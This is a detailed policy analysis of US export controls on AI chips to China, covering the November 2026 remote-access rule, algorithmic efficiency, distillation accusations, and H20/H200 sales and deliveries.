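The first serious proposal, which BIS made in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreigner used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would have collected information but banned very little. It applied only to American providers, so it didn't cover a Singaporean company with its own Nvidia chips. BIS had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reporting requirement.

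A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access, as it already can for exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it, and the House passed it again in January 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed the bill among legislation "on the way" on 4 December.

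Meanwhile, BIS took limited steps to restrict remote access. In May 2025 it warned that existing controls could apply if a cloud provider knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but providers will seldom know this. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, required buyers to screen their own customers so that prohibited parties could not use the chips remotely.

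The May 2026 guidance covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier, and some exporters may have concluded that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had also lapsed. According to Greenberg Traurig, that requirement remained fully in force. The clarification affected Chinese groups that wanted to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary, but it did not restrict renting chips from another company.

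### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. Under the rule, whether moving a chip requires a licence depends on what the seller knows about how a data centre will use it. Contrary to some news reports, the rule does not treat remote access itself as an export, probably because BIS still lacks the power that the Remote Access Security Act would give it.

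#### The end-use control and its threshold

An exporter needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that advanced chips or servers will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Officials review applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, but the exemption may be hard to apply to a customer such as ByteDance, which runs TikTok's recommendations and also trains large language models.

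"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or 95 servers with eight chips each. With B300s, at roughly 60,000 TPP apiece, it is only about 200 chips.

A company below the threshold could not keep up with leading companies, which train on clusters of 100,000 chips or more, but it could train a model that was very good two years ago. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024 on H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. The same work would take about five months on 760 such chips.

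#### Linked data centres

A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s at each of 20 sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS therefore counts "linked data centers" together, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

This probably works better against training than against running finished models. Sites that train one model together need fast connections, which would tend to make them count as linked. A finished model can run as separate copies at 20 sites that never communicate. If unrelated operators own the sites, they may not know about each other.

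#### Later changes of use

Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses the banks as customers, and a year later rents the chips to a company in Shenzhen. Nobody exports anything at that point, but American export law also covers "in-country transfers", which include a change in how somebody uses an item within the same foreign country. BIS applies that concept here, so the Thai operator needs a licence before the rental begins. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

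Data centres that already served Chinese-owned companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". For an operator that needs new chips every year or two, being cut off from American suppliers could be worse than a fine.

#### Five countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. A Malaysian hospital that wants one H100 server for its own research now has to apply, unless an exception covers it. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

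Sales to buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided the exporter reports them, but the end-use control still applies. A supplier that knew an American cloud company in Johor planned to rent 1,000 H100s to Alibaba would still need a licence to sell the company those chips.

BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond by imposing import restrictions or new licence requirements, or by lowering their standing in the export control system.

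### Shipments and contracts since the rule

Chip sellers reacted within days and went further than the rule required. Nvidia warned its customers about the legal risk of serving Chinese clients, as Morales (2026) reported on 17 November in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The company had previously refused to supply cloud firms that rented more than half their chips to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply cloud firms that will rent any capacity to Chinese companies. A Chinese carmaker that wants to rent 50 chips is well under the legal threshold but may be unable to find a cloud firm that will serve it.

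Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia has asked the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. They also relay reports that Dell and Super Micro have told buyers in those countries that they cannot deliver existing orders, and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work. Delayed contracts may still go ahead once the licences arrive, so the permanent loss could be much smaller.

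Thousands of B300s have gone up for resale, many of them meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Stan reports that the price of renting one fell by about 7 per cent in a month, and some Asian operators are now looking for American customers. A price drop that small suggests that other users are renting most of the capacity that Chinese companies no longer can, although rental prices also change for reasons unrelated to export rules.

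### Objections and replies

Lawyers have focused on whether the limit applies to each Chinese-owned customer or to all of them combined. The rule's preamble refers in one place to computing for "an entity" with a Chinese parent and in another to computing for "companies". If a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms, each firm is far below the limit, but the total of 1,000 is above it. Morrison Foerster's summary appears to apply the limit to the total, and the firm names aggregation as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

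Compliance will cost most for companies whose customers are hardest to trace. BIS expects data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a cloud company that sells through resellers may not know who its users are. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, pointed to this burden for Southeast Asian operators in August. A cloud company may also have thousands of small customers to check, whereas a chip seller has a few large ones. BIS nonetheless calls the new control a "logical extension" of the requirement, in place since 2023, that chip sellers check for Chinese parent companies.

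Including the Southeast Asian countries is easier to defend than including Brazil, because the best-known diversion cases took place in Southeast Asia. BIS says only that all five countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. TikTok's plans for a large data centre in north-eastern Brazil may have influenced that country's inclusion, but this is a guess. The exception for American-owned buyers helps American cloud companies and looks like protection for them. It also has a security rationale, since a US court can compel an American parent company to hand over records much more easily than it can compel a Malaysian one.

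The rule also makes assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but contestable". An operator that signed a Chinese customer in 2025 could cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014. Officials could answer that those opinions never excused a seller who knew the real owner of the chips was Chinese. That answer may succeed against a front company, but it is much weaker against an independent operator.

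It is also unclear how willingly the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will enforce the rule. BIS announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, concluded that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused the department of standing in the way. Commerce officials nevertheless handle the licence applications, and case-by-case review gives them room to be lenient.

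### Whether renting is safer than selling

A respectable argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips is that the chips stay with an operator outside China. The operator knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, and can cut off access in minutes. If a Chinese developer rents 10,000 chips for three years and Washington forces the contract to end after one, the developer loses two-thirds of the computing it had counted on. It would have lost none if it had bought the chips and installed them in China.

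But cutting off a developer's access does not take back the models it has already trained. If each training run takes three months, a developer cut off after a year has already downloaded four models, which it can run at home on Huawei's chips. The operator may also see very little of what the customer is doing, because it normally promises not to look at customers' data. The operator, not the US government, has the power to monitor customers and cut them off, and an operator that depends on Chinese customers or Chinese loans has strong reasons not to use it.

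Before November 2026, Chinese companies rented the computing and nobody had to report it, so the United States had most of the drawbacks of renting and few of the advantages. Licensing could change that if BIS attaches conditions, such as regular reports on who uses the chips and a duty to disconnect a customer on request. Refusing every application would deny Chinese developers more computing, but the United States would lose information about what they are doing, and the refusals would push them towards smuggled chips and Huawei.

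American officials could watch and disconnect Chinese customers most easily in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, because a chip that stays in the country is not exported. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Johor without a licence could therefore look for them in Texas.

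## How better algorithms and shared models weaken a hardware control

A Chinese developer that cannot get more chips, even abroad, can still use the ones it has more efficiently. Export controls limit how many operations a developer can perform, but its models' capabilities depend on that number multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a sixth of the operations, the developer can do with 1,000 chips what used to take 6,000, without importing any more.

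Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the operations. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved only 11-fold in that time.

### Leaders gain too

A method that saves operations is useful to everyone who knows it, including the companies that already have the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, therefore distinguish two effects. Under the "access effect", the cost of reaching a given performance falls, so more developers can afford it. They cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93 per cent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop that reflects cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Under the "performance effect",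 the same spending buys better performance, so a leader with ten times the chips can use the new method to train an even better model.

Efficiency gains thus let a laggard reach a given capability later than the leader and at lower cost, without necessarily narrowing the gap between them. How much this damages a chip control depends on the control's aim. If the United States wants to prevent China from ever having, say, a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, better algorithms could defeat the policy within a few years. They do much less harm to a policy meant to keep the United States ahead.

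Pilz and colleagues describe several exceptions. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra chips gain the leader almost nothing and everyone else catches up. Recognising vehicles in satellite images might be a military example. In direct contests such as algorithmic trading, however, even a slightly better model can yield most of the winnings.

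### How long a tenfold shortage lasts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A developer with a tenth of a leader's computing can then work out how long it will take to match what the leader can do today:

delay in years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's computing power is about 15 months behind. Suppose the leader trains a model in January 2026 with 10²⁶ operations and the laggard can use only 10²⁵. By April 2027 methods are ten times as efficient, so the laggard can produce an equally good model. By then the leader, with its original chips, can train a model that would have taken 10²⁷ operations in January 2026.

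The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe. The three generations imply gains of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold a year, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

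| Efficiency gain per year | Delay with a tenth of the computing |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (the AlexNet rate, 2012 to 2019) | 51 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

These delays apply only if neither developer adds chips. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold difference in computing corresponds to about 0.39 points, and the best models have gained about 0.55 points a year from computing and algorithms together. If both developers expand and the laggard always has a tenth of the leader's computing, the laggard would trail by about eight months.

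The calculation also assumes that the laggard learns of each new method as soon as the leader does. Pilz and colleagues point out that this has become less true. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Methods now spread mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs, and independent discovery. If they reach the laggard a year late, the 15 months become 27. Chinese developers also develop their own methods, and when they publish them, as DeepSeek has done, American competitors with more chips can use them too.

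Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress saves the same proportion of operations at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help more in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵. If the benefit grows steadily in between, a developer limited to 10²⁴, a tenth as many operations, would still get about a 3-fold gain and so lose only part of the benefit.

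Barnett warns that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the computing needed for a given result fell sixfold a year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to what a high-end gaming card can do in a year after about six years. This estimate assumes that methods developed on huge clusters help a single card just as much, which is a much bolder assumption than it is for smaller gaps in computing power.

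### What Chinese developers have done with weaker chips

DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known evidence that good methods can make up for restricted hardware. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which the company valued at $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. Part of the saving came from a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

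DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 covers only the final training run and, as the company said, excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. It is closer to the cost of repeating the run with a known method than to the cost of developing that method. Because the H800 lacked only the H100's fast links, V3 is good evidence that engineers can work around slow connections, but it provides little evidence about what a developer short of computing power could do.

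Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is a better test because Tencent trained it on H20s, which are much slower at arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues examined the training code and found well-known techniques. Tencent used a mixture of experts and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as with 32-bit numbers. It also split the model across many chips with DeepSpeed, a free software library from Microsoft, and let the chips exchange data without going through the main processor.

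Tencent reported 52 billion active weights and 7 trillion tokens, so the run took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H20s would have finished it in about six weeks, and a company of Tencent's size can afford such a run.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has eroded the American lead. But the techniques were not secret or specific to the H20. Gupta and colleagues note that American university laboratories rely on similar techniques because they are also short of chips, and that a company with 10,000 H100s could use such techniques to train a much larger model in the same six weeks.

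### Copying a model instead of training one

A developer can avoid most of the training by starting from a model whose weights are public, such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Pilz and colleagues describe such releases as irreversible. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, small enough to download in a few hours. Training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors, but a few are enough to run it. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips have 1,152 gigabytes of memory in total, so a single server of Chinese chips could hold a terabyte of weights.

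Open weights undermine chip controls most when the released model is better than anything Chinese developers could train. This happens less often now that some of the strongest open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi, are Chinese. Open weights still reduce the computing China needs, because smaller companies can build on one developer's model instead of each training their own.

The best American models are not open, but competitors can still learn from them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that developers commonly and legitimately distill their own models into smaller versions, but said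 that these campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude. American agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a complaint against Moonshot later that month.

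*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. The accusers do have a commercial interest. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* also notes that the disclosures do not measure how much the practice contributes to Chinese AI.

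If the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. Distillation is more useful later, when the developer teaches the model to reason or write code, because good answers from a stronger model can replace a lot of trial and error. The computing behind those answers took place on the American company's own chips, so a control on chip exports does not prevent it.

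Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, relays a report that Zhang Yiming, founder of the large Chinese developer ByteDance, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait until someone else has trained a model worth copying, so distillation helps it follow the leader but not overtake.

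### How much computing a leading model takes

Developers usually keep their training figures secret, but Anthropic disclosed some in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compared ways of tracking AI progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. A commenter there points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could have used more.

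At the same assumed 40 per cent of top speed, 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Those chips have only about 5 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, so China probably has enough chips for a training run of this size despite the controls. The controls limit rented chips more tightly. Without a licence, a data centre abroad may provide Chinese-owned companies with only about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years for the same run.

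A Chinese developer with enough chips for the run would also need Anthropic's methods to produce an equally good model. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, part of Anthropic's lead comes from secrets that chip controls do not protect and that a departing employee or a hacker could take to a competitor.

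McCandlish also says that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude. If they also overestimated it for earlier models, then Ho and colleagues attributed too much of the progress to computing power, so algorithms improved faster than sixfold a year.

### What else developers need chips for

Developers need chips for more than the final training run. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A failed experiment uses as many operations as a successful one, so a developer with few chips can test fewer ideas and depends more on luck in choosing them.

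A model's capability can depend heavily on the later stages of training. In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but their scores on the company's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were also almost equal after the first stage but scored 127 and 142.5. Kaplan attributes such jumps to reinforcement learning. Because the model has to generate many attempts at each task, this stage also needs chips that are good at running models, which was the H20's strength.

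Better algorithms let a laggard train a model with fewer chips, but a leader with more chips still has more left for everything else. Suppose a leader has 1 million H100s, a laggard has 100,000, and each sets aside 32,000 for a final training run. The leader has 968,000 left for research and customers, and the laggard has 68,000, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Even if better algorithms shrank the final run to almost nothing, the ratio would still be 10 to 1. With equally efficient models, the leader could serve ten times as many users or run ten times as many copies of its model on a problem.

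Chinese executives have complained about this shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories devoted huge amounts of computing power to next-generation research while his team used most of its own to meet demand. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse models that trail the best, but neither man had an obvious reason to make American controls look effective.

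Computing power may also come to determine who finds better algorithms. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more algorithmic research, even if training runs do not grow much. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that leaders could use their advantage to deploy more and better automated researchers. A company with ten times the chips could run ten times as many automated researchers. If it did not publish their findings, laggards would lose much of the help they have had from better methods.

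## Selling older chips to China: the dispute over dependence and self-reliance

The United States could relieve much of the shortage that Chinese developers complain about by selling them chips a generation behind its best. The Trump administration has offered to do this twice, with the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026, in return for a share of the sales revenue. Each time, the Chinese government held its companies back from buying the chips.

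### What each side thinks a sale does

Supporters of sales think that restricting them strengthens the Chinese competitor the restrictions are meant to hold back. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gets the revenue, users and bug reports it needs to improve. Most Chinese companies would choose a decent Nvidia chip if they could, because their engineers already write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching means rewriting and retesting their code. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese revenue on research. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was still making this case in December 2026, warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to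 sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

Opponents reply that China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States sells, so exported chips only add to its computing power. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, describes a "portfolio approach" in which Beijing pays for a domestic industry while Chinese companies keep using the best foreign chips they can get. He argues that China knows Washington could cut off supplies at any time, and that a temporary pause in the restrictions does not change that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. In a statement from the House Intelligence Committee (2026), Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, called for ending Beijing's access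 to American and allied technology.

Much of this disagreement is about how many Chinese chips each American chip displaces. Suppose Chinese customers want 3 million AI chips a year and Chinese factories can make 1 million. If Nvidia sells those customers another million, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they make, and China has a million more chips. If Chinese factories could make 3 million, the same sale would leave a million Chinese chips without a buyer. American sales therefore do least to hold back Chinese chipmakers when those chipmakers are short of capacity, as they were in 2026.

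Sales could still hurt Huawei by lowering the prices it can charge. Huawei raised its prices steeply in 2026, which would have been harder if customers could have bought H200s freely.

### From the H20 to the H200

The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped sales of the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the change was part of a trade deal under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump set a further condition, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China.

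By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted senior Chinese leaders. Whether or not the remark changed their decision, a government has an obvious reason to refuse chips when a rival announces that it plans to make the country dependent on them. IFP reported that by October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another downgraded Nvidia chip.

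In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance. "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", he wrote in a post quoted by ArcaMax.

BIS set the terms for these sales in its January 2026 rule. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within the rule's technical limits, while the B30A exceeds the TPP limit. The cap tied to American shipments still allows large sales of a chip that sold well in the United States. If American customers have received 2 million H200s, 1 million can go to China.

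The buyer must also adopt compliance procedures, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The vetting is supposed to keep the chips out of military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. An inspector might be able to confirm that a server is in a commercial data centre, but that check doesn't cover the models trained on it. Bresnick reports that DeepSeek, which trains on American hardware, appears repeatedly in the Chinese military's procurement documents.

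### How many chips arrived

The United States approved the sale of far more AI chips to China than companies delivered. The licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

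| Stage | AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies requested | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved, December 2025 to May 2026 | about 880,000 |
| Reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| In mainland China, on Grunewald's November estimate | about 40,000 |

The Chinese government was responsible for most of the gap between approvals and deliveries. *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu) reports that in January 2026 the government ordered a block on H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chip unless necessary. Lutnick confirmed on 22 April that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. More Chinese buyers had American licences by July, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

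Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. *The Information* reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy a limited number of chips for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running finished models. The first deliveries arrived by late August. Each company's American licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

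By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the report is right, those chips had already cleared the American export control and only China's import control was holding them up.

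The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If an H200 costs $30,000, that revenue would cover 80,000 chips, while the reported stockpile of 600,000 would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

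On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies still wanted American chips. At the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including the server, while a Huawei 950DT card cost a little over 250,000 yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

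Chinese companies and the Chinese government want different things, which the argument for keeping China dependent overlooks. The companies would probably have bought hundreds of thousands of H200s. The government let them have a few for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserved running models for domestic suppliers. This fits Bresnick's account well. It is a problem for supporters of sales, because Chinese companies can't become dependent on chips that their government keeps out, even if the United States licenses the sale.

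### What large sales would have added

The best-known forecasts come from the Institute for Progress, which opposes the sales. Its estimate for the B30A converts all chips into B300 equivalents. American companies would produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. Customers in the United States would get three-quarters of the American output that did not go to China, or about 5.17 million, and partner countries the rest. The calculation is then simple, provided chipmakers can produce extra chips for China without taking any from other customers:

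American lead = 5.17 million ÷ (167,000 + chips reaching China)

| Assumption for 2026 | B300 equivalents reaching China | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 0 | 31-fold |
| No exports, smuggling equal to 4% of planned American output | about 276,000 | 11.7-fold |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | about 1.1 million | 4-fold |

China accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. In the most aggressive scenario, in which other American chip companies also sell comparable products, China ends up 1.1 times ahead.

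These ratios vary widely because Chinese production is so small. Modest smuggling cuts the lead by almost two-thirds, even if American customers get just as many chips. The initial estimate of the lead may also be too high. IFP put Chinese output at 2.4 per cent of the American total, whereas Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone would produce almost 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

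The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) applies the same method to the H200. It assumes that China would spend as much as in the B30A case but get 70 per cent as much computing power for the money, that the Chinese government would add up to $15 billion in subsidies, and that some newer chips would still be smuggled in. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. With unlimited H200 exports, it would gain 1.3 to 4 times as much, or 2.1 to 6.7 times as much if American developers made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 does not support.

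When the institute published its forecast in December 2025, Beijing had not restricted the H200, so the institute expected Chinese companies to buy it eagerly. It had also predicted that any Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's chips would be short-lived or limited, because domestic factories could not meet demand. The restrictions were still in force a year later. The forecasts are therefore more useful for understanding what unlimited sales could do than for judging what the policy did.

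An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so the 880,000 licensed chips come to at least 880,000 H100e, about as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole of 2026. About 40,000 of the licensed chips, less than 5 per cent, entered the mainland. Beijing's import policy therefore did more than BIS to limit Chinese computing in 2026.

Supply shortages also weaken the argument that Chinese revenue pays for American research. The H200 and Nvidia's newer chips use much of the same memory, packaging and foundry capacity. When that capacity is scarce, a chip made for China replaces one that Nvidia could sell elsewhere, so losing the Chinese sale costs Nvidia much less than the chip's full price. The argument would be stronger if demand fell and Nvidia had spare capacity.

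### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. The national fund it set up in 2014 raised about 139 billion yuan. In 2015, the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" called for much greater self-sufficiency in chips. China set up a second fund of about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), in 2024.

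Only the 2014 fund is clean evidence of what China would have done without pressure, because the United States had cut off ZTE and put Huawei on the Entity List before the second fund began. The growth in the funds is consistent with the controls having accelerated the programme, but also with a government that kept raising its spending on an industry it already considered vital.

State funding and targets had achieved little by 2020. The research firm IC Insights estimated that companies with headquarters in China made only about 6 per cent of the chips sold there that year. One reason is that Chinese manufacturers did not want to buy from unproven domestic suppliers when better foreign products were available. Export controls changed this, because a company that might lose its American supplier overnight has a reason to test a Chinese one, even if doing so has drawbacks. This is probably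 the best argument that denying China chips speeds up its self-reliance, because it explains why companies began to cooperate with a policy the state had been pushing for years.

#### Market shares

Kumar and Sahu report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10 per cent in 2020 to 41 per cent in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95 per cent to under 60 per cent. Supporters of sales can cite these figures as the result they warned about.

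A share can rise without any growth in domestic production, though. In a market with 100 Chinese chips and 900 foreign ones, controls that cut the foreign chips to 150 would raise the Chinese share from 10 to 40 per cent, even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before. China's output did grow in these years, so the example overstates the effect, but part of the 41 per cent certainly reflects missing imports. Beijing's own bans on Nvidia chips in 2025 also pushed the share up. According to Bresnick, Beijing has since told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers and told chip factories to buy half of their tools at home.

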